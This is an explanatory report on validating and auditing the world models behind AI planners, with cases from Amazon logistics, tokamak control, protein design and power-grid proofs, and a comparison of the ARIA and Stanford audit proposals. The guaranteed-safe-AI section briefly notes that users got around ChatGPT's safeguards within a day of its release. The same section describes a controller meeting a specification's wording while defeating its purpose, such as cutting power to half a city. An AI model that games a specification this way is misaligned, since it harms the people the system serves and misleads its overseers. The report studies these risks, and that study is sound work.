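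The assumption fails in a few cases. When a product sells out, the records show how many units Amazon sold but not how many more it could have sold, so the simulator has to use an estimate of demand. If that estimate is too low, the policy will order too little, the product will sell out again, and the new records will seem to confirm the estimate. Suppliers can also respond to a large order by sending it late or in parts. In 2023, Sohrab Andaz, Carson Eisenach and colleagues added a learned model of deliveries. They used data from a field trial to test whether it could predict deliveries for orders placed by a different policy, which is the right kind of test for a planner's model.

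### The stock-ordering trial

Madeka and colleagues also tested their learned policy at Amazon. They randomly assigned thousands of products to either the policy or Amazon's existing system and compared the two groups over several months. Products under the learned policy had about 12 per cent less stock, and the difference in revenue was not statistically significant.

A randomized trial like this avoids the circular evidence that Bastani and colleagues found in management research, where studies often used the same model to produce a decision and to evaluate it. But a small loss of revenue could still cancel the saving. Suppose a group of products brings in $100 million of revenue a year with a profit margin of 30 per cent, and Amazon holds $15 million of stock at a yearly cost of 20 per cent. Cutting the stock by 12 per cent saves $360,000 a year. A 1.2 per cent fall in revenue would reduce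 profit by the same amount, so the trial has to be precise enough to rule out a fall that small.

Products in a trial can also affect one another. A customer who finds one kettle sold out may buy another from the comparison group, which makes the learned policy look worse than it is. The trial can also make the policy look better than it will be when Amazon extends it to all its kettles. If demand suddenly jumps, as it did for many goods in March 2020, every kettle may run out at once, leaving customers with no substitute.

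Amazon published the method, and one of the paper's authors, Sham Kakade, was also a professor at Harvard. Outside readers can check the mathematics, but they can't rerun the trial or the simulator without Amazon's sales records.

### Predicting the traffic of warehouse robots

Amazon's warehouses have a million robots, many of which carry shelves of goods to workers who pick items from them. The robots get in each other's way. In July 2025, Amazon announced DeepFleet, a set of AI models that it said would cut the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent.

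Ameya Agaskar and colleagues at Amazon described the models a month later in *DeepFleet*. They had trained four designs to predict where robots will go next, using the recorded positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots. They tested the designs by comparing predicted paths and delays with recorded ones. The two most promising designs rely mainly on information from near each robot and update robots at different times instead of all at once.

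These tests measure how well the model predicts traffic, not the 10 per cent saving, and Amazon's announcement didn't describe a trial, a comparison group or a margin of error. The recorded traffic comes from the old way of directing the robots. A planner that uses DeepFleet to find quieter routes will send more robots down them, and the model may have few examples of what happens when those routes fill up.

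Amazon can't test a new traffic planner by randomly assigning individual robots to it, because all the robots share the floor. It could instead switch between the old and new planners from shift to shift in the same warehouse, excluding data from the first minutes of each shift while traffic adjusts to the change. It could also randomly assign whole warehouses, but it would need many of them because warehouses differ.

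### Whose risks a company's own trial can measure

For ordering kettles, a good trial may be better than an outside audit. Amazon loses money if the policy orders badly, can measure the loss within months, and can go back to the old system. An auditor reading the code for that long would probably learn less about whether the policy works.

Other people's losses are less likely to appear in the results. A policy that keeps stock low might send suppliers smaller, less regular orders, so they have to hold the spare stock instead. Faster robots could bring shelves to workers at a pace that hurts them. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon had studied the link between work speed and injuries and rejected changes that might have slowed the work down. Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents.

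A company that counts injuries may still miss a rise in a small trial. Suppose two warehouses each have 1,000 workers and usually record 6 injuries per 100 workers a year, or 30 each in six months. If the new planner raises the rate in one of them by 10 per cent, that adds three injuries, but the difference between the warehouses has a standard deviation of nearly 8 from chance alone. If each side of the trial instead had 25 warehouses with 2,000 workers each, the same increase would add 150 injuries against a standard deviation of about 55, before allowing for differences between the buildings. Amazon has enough warehouses to run that trial. A labour inspector or a union would need the company's cooperation, or a legal right to the records, to learn the result.

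Driverless cars raise the same problem on public roads, where pedestrians are part of the trial without having agreed to it. A robotaxi company can measure passengers' waiting times in a week, but it may need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure its rate of fatal crashes. Track tests and an independent check of the simulator can find some dangerous errors, and they are the only protection pedestrians have before the cars go out.

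## Learned models in fusion control and molecular design

Optimizers in fusion control and molecular design search imperfect models, much as a driving policy trains in an imperfect simulator. But researchers in both fields can usually test the results soon enough to correct the model, and a failure seldom hurts anyone. A fusion laboratory can run a new controller on its machine for a second and see whether it keeps the plasma confined, and a biochemist can make a designed protein and measure whether it binds to its target.

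### A magnet controller trained in a simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds. Engineers usually design separate controllers for its position, current and shape, and redo much of the work for each new shape.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV. They proceeded as follows:

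1. They wrote a score that rewards the policy for keeping the plasma close to a target current and outline.
2. A simulator called FGE calculated how the plasma responds to the voltages on TCV's 19 control coils. It assumes that magnetic force balances the plasma's pressure, and doesn't model how heat spreads.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the policy over simulated runs of up to a second, with 5,000 copies of the simulator working in parallel. This usually took one to three days.
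4. They loaded the finished policy onto TCV. A conventional controller started each plasma and then handed over to the policy, which read about 90 sensors and set all 19 voltages 10,000 times a second.

FGE models some plasma states poorly, and Degrave and colleagues knew which ones. Whenever a simulated plasma entered one of these states, the program stopped the run and gave the policy a large negative score, so the search couldn't exploit the simulator's errors there. The team calls this learned-region avoidance and also used it to handle a hardware fault. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction, so the team penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to cross zero with a higher voltage.

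This defence covers only errors the designers already know about. For conditions they couldn't know in advance, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, they drew a new value for each run from a range seen in past experiments and did not give it to the policy.

The policies worked on TCV without further tuning. In the main test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in current and 0.75 cm in shape, compared with goals of 5 kA and 2 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

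Even this test relied partly on a model, because no instrument measures the plasma's outline directly. After each shot, a program inferred the outline from magnetic readings, using the same force-balance equation as FGE. The program typically agrees to within about 1 cm with an outline reconstructed from images, so the 0.75 cm figure is less certain than it looks. The plasma's survival, however, can be confirmed without a model.

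Other groups have since run learned magnetic controllers on several machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports successful tests on high-performance plasmas at DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a related method, but lists routine use as future work.

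### TORAX and the people who check it

To plan a whole experiment, physicists also need to predict temperature and density. In 2024, Google DeepMind released TORAX, an open-source simulator of heat, particles and electric current in the plasma's core. The paper *TORAX* (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the slowest of three solvers took 22 seconds to simulate 80 seconds of start-up on ITER, the tokamak under construction in France. That is fast enough for an optimizer to try many plans.

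Citrin and colleagues checked TORAX against an older simulator, RAPTOR, and the two agreed to within about 1 per cent once the simulated plasma had settled. Both programs used the same fixed rates of heat flow, so the comparison helped verify the code but couldn't show whether real plasma loses heat at those rates. Federico Felici, who created RAPTOR, is also one of TORAX's authors.

*TokaGrad* (2026) then checked a newer simulator against TORAX, again with the same heat-flow formula in both, so this was verification too.

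The main commercial user of TORAX is Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company building a tokamak called SPARC, which is meant to release more energy from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma. According to Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025), CFS uses TORAX every day, and AI agents will use it to search for the operating plans that produce the most energy. Google DeepMind said its growing network of collaborators would make it possible to validate TORAX against past tokamak data, so the evidence for the model was being developed at the same time as the search tools.

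Google has also invested in CFS, and three CFS employees are co-authors of a 2024 talk by Citrin, Bodenstein and colleagues, also titled *TORAX*. The builder therefore has a stake in its user's success, and the user helps to build the model. This overlap is less worrying than it would be at a bank, because neither company gains from a simulator that overstates SPARC's performance once the machine is running. Anyone can inspect the code and contribute to it, but nobody has a duty to audit it, and *TORAX* isn't an officially supported Google product, according to its PyPI page.

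In late August, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would begin operating in the coming months. CFS plans to start with low-power plasmas and raise the power gradually, so each step can test the model slightly beyond the conditions it has already matched. A digital version of SPARC will learn from every pulse, according to Antipov (2026) in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*. CFS designed SPARC to release more than ten times the energy it needs to break even. If that margin is real, the operators can reach their first goal with a plan whose predicted performance is well below the model's optimum.

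### Controllers that have only met a simulator

Simulation can't always show whether an optimizer has found a good strategy or exploited a bad prediction. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a controller to start up plasmas on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, in a simulator from their own company, Next Step Fusion. They say they assume the simulator is verified. In 1,024 simulated start-ups, the controller got the plasma into the required shape, clear of the wall, in 86 per cent and still had it there at the end in 58 per cent.

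During the change of shape, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. Nearly every version of it did this. Adishchev and colleagues argue that the stretching makes the change smoother and the plasma more stable. They may be right, but a policy that exploited an error in the simulator could behave the same way. A few shots on EAST would probably show which explanation is correct.

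Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, used a better test that still doesn't require a real tokamak. They trained a policy for an ITER-sized plasma in TORAX with one formula for heat flow, then tested it with two others. They also varied the plasma's density and heating. They report that control remained robust. This rules out a policy that depends on the quirks of one heat-flow formula, but all three versions run in TORAX and share its other assumptions.

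A controller can also learn from a machine's own records. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past shots at the DIII-D tokamak, then used them to train policies that control how fast different layers of the plasma rotate. They name model exploitation as a danger, but in their comparison, policies with penalties for uncertainty did worse than one trained across all 25 networks without a penalty. The policy without a penalty had an error of 29.5, compared with 32.1 for the best method with penalties and more than 80 for the worst.

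That comparison scored the policies by averaging predictions from the same 25 networks, so it would miss any error the networks share. Sonker and colleagues then ran the free policy on DIII-D and describe the results as promising, which is much better evidence that it works. The run doesn't show that a cautious policy would have done worse, since they ran only the free one there.

### Predicting a shot before running it

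In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) repeatedly corrected their model using results from the TCV tokamak. They wanted to shut down high-performance plasmas without a disruption, a sudden loss of control that dumps the plasma's energy into the machine. Their model combined physical equations with neural networks and was trained on 311 past shutdowns. Only five of these came from high-performance plasmas, and all five were incomplete.

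The experiment took nine shots. The first optimized shutdown reached its goal before the plasma disrupted, but the plasma had strayed from its planned shape because of an old software fault. The team used two shots to fix the fault. In the next shot, the plasma disrupted because small errors in the gap between plasma and wall had made it much less stable. The training had assumed that the gap would be exact, so Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the simulation and trained again.

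On the last day, Wang and colleagues recorded the model's predictions before each shot. All four shutdowns succeeded, including two at a current 20 per cent higher than in the earlier shots. TCV had no shutdown data for such plasmas at that current. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few shots, because a tokamak's behaviour drifts with conditions such as the state of its walls.

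### Why a search for the best protein leaves its data behind

Designers of proteins, drugs and materials use surrogate models in much the same way. A laboratory measures some candidates, a network learns to predict the measured property, and an optimizer searches for the design with the highest predicted value. An unconstrained search moves away from the measured designs.

Suppose a laboratory wants a more active enzyme. It knows twelve mutations that each raise activity by 10 per cent of the original level, and it has measured variants with up to four of them. Each mutation also makes the folded protein less stable by 1 kilocalorie per mole, and the original has 7 to spare. With $k$ mutations, the real activity is about

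$$a(k)=\frac{1+0.1k}{1+e^{(k-7)/0.59}}.$$

The numerator is the gain from the mutations, and the rest of the formula is the share of molecules that stay folded at room temperature. With up to four mutations, nearly all molecules stay folded, so the surrogate learns only the numerator.

| Mutations | Predicted activity | Real activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 (the most in the data) | 1.4 | 1.39 |
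| 5 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 2.2 | Less than 0.01 |

The optimizer picks all twelve mutations, and the resulting protein doesn't fold. The surrogate's predictions were almost perfect for every variant the laboratory had measured, so testing it on held-out variants from the same experiment would not have revealed the problem.

A more flexible surrogate would make errors in both directions, but the search would still tend to move away from the data, because most designs are far from it. A protein of 100 amino acids has about $5\times10^{11}$ variants with four changes and $2\times10^{30}$ with twelve. Even if large overestimates of a design's quality are rare, a search among that many designs will find some.

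One defence is to make the surrogate pessimistic about the designs that the search likes. In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues at Berkeley proposed training it to minimize

$$\text{prediction error}+\alpha\left(\bar f_{\text{search}}-\bar f_{\text{data}}\right),$$

where $\bar f_{\text{search}}$ is the average prediction for designs that an optimizer finds and $\bar f_{\text{data}}$ the average for measured ones. A larger $\alpha$ pushes down the predictions for unfamiliar designs. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing where the real activity falls, and too high a value would keep the search from finding the variant with five mutations, the best one in the table.

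Another defence is to stay close to proteins that are known to work. In 2022, Justas Dauparas and his team at the University of Washington described proteins that colleagues had designed by searching for sequences whose structures the neural network AlphaFold predicted with confidence. Most were insoluble when produced in bacteria. The team kept the predicted shapes but generated new sequences for them with a second network, trained on natural proteins. Of 96 new versions, 73 were soluble. The shapes had been reasonable, and the fault lay in the original sequences, which the search had fitted to AlphaFold.

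The laboratory can also test designs in batches. If it makes a few variants with five, six, eight and twelve mutations, it will see the collapse in the first batch. It can then retrain the surrogate and use it to concentrate the second batch around five mutations. Failed variants cost little to make and provide training data that successful ones can't.

### How many optimized designs work in the laboratory

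Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported a direct test in *Nature* in 2025. Their program, BindCraft, designs small proteins that attach to a chosen target. It adjusts a sequence step by step until AlphaFold2 predicts that the protein will attach firmly, the kind of search that produced the insoluble proteins. Another network then rewrites much of the sequence outside the contact area, and a version of AlphaFold2 trained only on single proteins checks the result.

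Every design tested in the laboratory had passed these checks. Across twelve targets, between 10 and 100 per cent of the tested designs attached, averaging about 46 per cent. That is an excellent rate for this field, but it means that about half of the favourable predictions were wrong, and an operator relying on the software alone couldn't have identified which ones.

Other methods have done less well. Also in 2025, Max Overath and colleagues collected laboratory results for 3,766 designed proteins and 15 targets, and found that about 12 per cent of the proteins attached to their targets. AlphaFold 3's confidence score for the contact area was the best single predictor of which ones would. That rate is good enough if tests are cheap, because a laboratory that tries 20 designs has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. If the rate for a difficult target is 1 per cent, the chance is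 only 18 per cent.

A hit rate by itself doesn't show how much the surrogate contributed, because some targets are easy. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT searched existing compounds for antibiotics and tested their model's worst candidates as well as its best. Of the 99 compounds with the highest predictions, 51 stopped bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 with the lowest. Testing even a small sample of designs that are expected to fail makes an audit much more informative, though most laboratories would rather not spend money on them.

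### When the laboratory can't give a quick answer

A shot on TCV lasts a second or two, a binding test takes days or weeks, and either can fail with little loss. A failed shot on a larger tokamak can do far more damage. TCV's unoptimized shutdowns disrupted with about 4 kilojoules of energy in the plasma, while the targets for the ITER-sized plasma in Choi and colleagues' simulation were 150 megajoules or more, at least 37,000 times as much. Wang and colleagues cite results from JET, a large tokamak in England, where raising the current by about 15 per cent increased the share of pulses that disrupted from roughly 20 to 50 per cent. A small step beyond the data can therefore be much riskier than the previous one. Degrave and colleagues warn that their controllers aren't guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic cut-off for machines that can't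 withstand them.

Quick drug tests may miss harm that takes months to appear. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, a promising hepatitis B drug, to 15 patients. Seven developed severe liver damage after about two months or more, and five of them died. Earlier animal studies hadn't revealed the danger. An optimizer that searches for molecules with strong binding and clean short-term tests has no data on such delayed harm. Retraining after each batch won't help, because evidence of that harm arrives long after the designers have chosen the next molecules.

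Laboratories also lose this check when they use one model to evaluate designs made with another. In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues in Linz searched by computer for drug-like molecules that scored highly on one surrogate model, then scored the results with similar surrogates that the search hadn't used. The first surrogate's scores rose well above the others'. Maxime Langevin and colleagues replied in 2022 that the surrogates already gave different scores to known molecules, so the gap didn't prove that the search had exploited the first surrogate. Neither group could settle the question with surrogates alone.

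Even a real experiment can depend on a model to interpret its result. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Software identified the powders from their X-ray patterns. The following year, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the structures the software had assigned. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, stood by its overall result. The critics could reanalyse the patterns because the A-Lab had published the X-ray data along with the software's identifications.

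## Two proposals for auditing world models

Florida sends experts to examine every hurricane model that home insurers use, but nobody does the same for most of the world models behind AI planners. Two recent proposals would have auditors examine the world model itself. One comes from researchers who want AI systems to come with mathematical proofs of safety, and a British public agency has backed it with £59 million. The other comes from Stanford University and mainly concerns models learned from video and sensor data.

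### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The approach they call guaranteed safe AI has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
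- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

An AI system can find the proof, and a much simpler program then checks it. People then only have to understand the checker, not the AI system or the proof.

They also rank world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A black-box simulator learned from data is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Human behaviour is too complicated to model exactly, so they suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them.

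### A proof about one power line

Electricity grids were an early candidate. Dalrymple (2025) writes in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand, partly because its staff can't tell how close the grid is to a blackout and so have to be cautious.

Suppose a controller decides every five minutes how much power a group of batteries should absorb or release, so that a line into a city carries as much cheap wind power as possible. The line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW).

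1. Grid engineers write the world model. The flow in each interval is the amount the controller schedules plus a forecast error. Based on past records, they assume that the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 MW.
2. The specification says that the chance of an overload on any day must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. An AI system trains the controller and proves that it never schedules more than 900 MW, whatever the demand and the state of the batteries.
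4. An overload therefore requires an error of more than 100 MW, or five standard deviations. A day has 288 intervals, so the chance is at most

$$288\,[1-\Phi(5)]\approx 0.00008,$$

or about 1 in 12,000. The checker accepts the proof, and the operator installs the controller.

The proof is only about the model. If the model is wrong, the proof is still correct, but the line may not be safe:

| The real grid | Chance of an overload per day |
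|---|---|
| Matches the model | 0.008% |
| Has forecast errors with a standard deviation of 25 MW | Up to 0.9% |
| Matches the model, except that a 150 MW solar farm in the city disconnects without warning twice a year | About 0.5% |

The last two rows assume that the line is scheduled to carry 900 MW. That will often be true, because the controller's goal is to import as much wind power as it can, and the proof allows hardly any more than that. In pursuing this goal, the controller pushes the grid to the point where the engineers' assumptions matter most.

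Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for how model error weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the power line, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million adds up to a 0.03 per cent chance of model error a day, three times the risk the specification allows. A million intervals is nine and a half years of operation, so it would take decades of records to confirm an error rate that low.

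The specification can be wrong too. A controller could prevent every overload by cutting power to half the city, so the engineers would also have to specify a limit on the chance of a power cut. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning, because the system can satisfy the specification's wording without achieving its purpose.

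### Who would write and review the model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to turn this design into working tools. The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes the world model as the "root of trust" and says that teams of humans must audit it. Experts in the field would write the model with help from AI assistants. Software would record every revision, and groups of affected people would help decide how much risk is acceptable. After deployment, a monitor would check whether incoming data still fit the model. If the proof failed for a new situation, a more cautious backup controller would take over.

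For the power line, the operator's engineers would probably write the model, and colleagues or outside consultants would review it. Reading the equations would help reviewers find a missing term or an implausible assumption, but not wrong protection settings supplied by the solar farm's owner, a common fault in American grid models. To find those, someone would have to check the equipment, and again after each software update.

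Much of the programme's work is still at an earlier stage. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, Birmingham, York and other universities that are designing the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs. One applied project concerns AI control of small devices connected to Britain's grid. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such control.

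### The programme turns to software

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned single grant of £18 million to a non-profit that would have developed the machine-learning side of the programme. General-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary skills to arrive without ARIA's help, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant.

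ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains, but the existing projects could finish, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

The new plan, which Ammann published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs and makes cybersecurity the first application. It also abandons Dalrymple's hope that the programme would persuade countries to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on that less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient.

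Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people should concentrate their auditing there. The tools are supposed to help by finding hidden assumptions and cases where a specification gives a surprising result. For fields such as climate and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that auditors may have to prove that a model is consistent rather than correct. This is a much weaker guarantee, because two climate models can both be consistent and match the same temperature record while their projections differ by a degree.

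Software is an easier place to start because its surroundings are mostly man-made. A proof about a program relies on assumptions about the processor, the memory and what an attacker can do. These assumptions can fail, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. But an operator can hire people to test the assumptions by attacking the system. In ARIA's current scheme, teams build verified software in eight-week cycles and a central red-teaming partner attacks the results. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the budget at £20 million. Because ARIA, rather than the builders, pays for the attacks, the scheme is closer to an audit than most software testing is.

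### Is the world too complex to model?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write a good enough model of anything as complicated as a city or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs accurate predictions only for the plan it carries out, while a guarantee has to hold for every plan the system might choose.

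Ammann's more practical reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as its claims are true. The engineers could say only that the solar farm will supply between zero and 150 MW, and require the proof to cover the whole range. The controller would then have to leave another 150 MW free, and could schedule no more than 750 MW. The line would be safe if the solar farm disconnected, but it would carry a sixth less power to the city at busy times. This approach also requires someone to think of the solar farm beforehand.

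Ammann accepts that the method doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for fields with well-established science and expects monitoring to catch some of the remaining errors. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the researchers drafted the original paper, likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

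He is right that "guarantee" is too strong a word, but a conditional proof and a monitor can still work well together. If the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 25 MW instead of 20, a monitor would probably detect the difference within a day, after 288 measurements, and the backup controller could lower the flow. The solar farm is a harder case because the measurements match the model's predictions until it first disconnects.

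### Cheaper proofs and the cost of measurement

In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified software as too expensive for most commercial use. Large formal proofs have since become much quicker to write, at least in mathematics. In September, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had started a project to do the same and expected it to take years.

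Ammann argues that AI could do the same for software. A US defence research programme had shown that verified components, such as the core of the seL4 operating system, could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But larger systems have needed disproportionately more work to verify.

The Fermat proof is evidence against the objection that formal proofs take too much work, though it doesn't show how soon software proofs will get easier. It also doesn't make validation easier. An AI system might prove the power-line controller safe in an afternoon, but the operator would still need months of records to estimate the forecast errors and a visit to the solar farm to read its settings. Easier proofs could even do harm if managers treat a proof based on a bad model as a reason to skip the visit.

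Proofs can still make validation more efficient. The proof for the power line uses the 20 MW figure and the assumption that no large plant disconnects, so a reviewer knows that these two claims need evidence. Someone testing a neural network trained on years of grid data doesn't get a list of assumptions to check.

### Stanford's third object of governance

The Stanford proposal concerns models that nobody can read in this way. In their July 2026 issue brief, Zhang and colleagues observe that AI policy has mostly dealt with content (what a system generates) and action (what a system may do and under whose oversight). They add a third subject, the validity of the learned environment. If a world model misrepresents physics, every robot trained in it can learn the error, and every certificate based on it can be wrong too.

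One proposal would make duties depend on how people use a model. A scene generator for concept art only has to produce convincing images, but a simulator for planning a bridge has to get the geometry and physics right. A planner inside a robot needs repeated tests in varied real conditions. Rules based on the type of model would be easy to get around, because individual systems increasingly combine scene generation, simulation and planning.

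Zhang and colleagues think independence should cover the choice of test conditions as well as the choice of tester. Suppose a city wants to buy a self-driving shuttle, and the vendor has 1,000 simulated scenes, 50 of which the shuttle fails. The vendor could produce a perfect score by picking 100 scenes that the shuttle passes, but if the city draws 100 at random, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A random draw won't reveal the problem if all 1,000 scenes have the wrong tyre grip, so Zhang and colleagues also want the city to be able to inspect the simulator and test the shuttle on real roads.

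Nobody has a settled method yet for deciding whether a learned world model is good enough for such uses. Zhang and colleagues want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop shared evaluation methods, and other agencies to define the operating conditions and the incidents that companies must report. Until those methods exist, current safety rules should continue to require thorough field tests. The researchers also want embodied systems such as robots to keep a time-stamped record of what they detected, concluded and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

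Under one recommendation, developers would protect privacy by deleting sensor data they no longer need for validation. This could hinder audits, because developers may not know what a later auditor will need. Tian and colleagues could trace the failures on the Wall task to faulty position labels only because the training data still existed.

Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs the world-model company World Labs, and Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. The brief discloses both facts and says that no outside body influenced the research. Still, rules based on use would suit World Labs, because the designers and film-makers who use its product would face few duties. But the recommendation is reasonable, since a badly modelled film set endangers nobody. It leaves open how much a model's builder owes to a customer who uses the product for something riskier.

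### Questions for a contract

A follow-up, Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, gives part of an answer by putting the main duty on whoever deploys the system. The deployer must establish that the learned environment is valid for the intended use before anyone relies on it. The follow-up adds this duty to an existing set of principles for AI and supplies questions that a buyer could put in a contract or an auditor could ask. Applied to the shuttle, they would include:

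- What does the simulator have to represent for this route, and which real measurements show that it does?
- In what conditions does it stop being reliable?
- Has someone independent tested whether performance in the simulator carries over to the road?
- What does the shuttle do when it meets conditions that the simulator left out?
- Who approved the evidence, and who can stop the service if the evidence turns out to be inadequate?

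The last question resembles the bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge, because the answer must be a person with the power to act. Stanford Law School also warns that attackers might target the learned environment by corrupting its training data or deceiving the sensors that update it.

The city can't answer most of these questions without the vendor's help. Before signing, while it still has bargaining power, it would have to demand the test data, access to the simulator and notice of each new version. A small city that buys six shuttles may not have much bargaining power even then.

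### Who audits, with what access, at whose expense

| | Guaranteed safe AI | Stanford brief |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Written models of well-understood systems | Models learned from data |
| Who audits | Human experts examine the model and specification, and software checks the proof | Evaluators independent of the developer, who also choose the test conditions |
| Access needed | The full model, specification and proof | The vendor's simulator or a validated alternative, and the real system |
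| Who pays | ARIA for the research; developers would have to supply the safety evidence | Governments, through research funding and purchasing |

Access could become a problem for guaranteed safe AI too. Ammann wants regulators to be able to check companies' proofs without seeing sensitive information. That would work well for proving a property of secret code. But if the hidden information included the world model, the regulator could confirm the proof without learning whether its assumptions were true.

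Neither proposal has a permanent auditor. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists the upkeep of its open-source tools as an unresolved question. A grid model would need someone to maintain it for as long as the controller runs. Stanford's plan depends on public agencies getting money and staff for work that developers now mostly do themselves.

An operator could combine the two approaches by using a written model and a proof for the power line, and letting an outside evaluator choose which assumptions to check on site. A proof about a learned driving simulator would be much less useful, because no expert could read the model.

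### Has anyone adopted them?

Neither proposal appears to have become law or a formal standard in 2026. The United Nations rules on automated driving, adopted a month before the Stanford brief, come closest to its approach because they require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible.

A European project called AI-EFFECT is building some of the public testing capacity that Zhang and colleagues want. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the project links laboratories in several countries to test AI for energy systems. It offers standardized test environments and certification procedures, so a grid operator could try a controller under conditions that its builder hadn't chosen.

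Britain is paying for the research on proofs, but its regulators lack powers that an auditor would need. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and legal powers to access AI models among the gaps in the country's rules.
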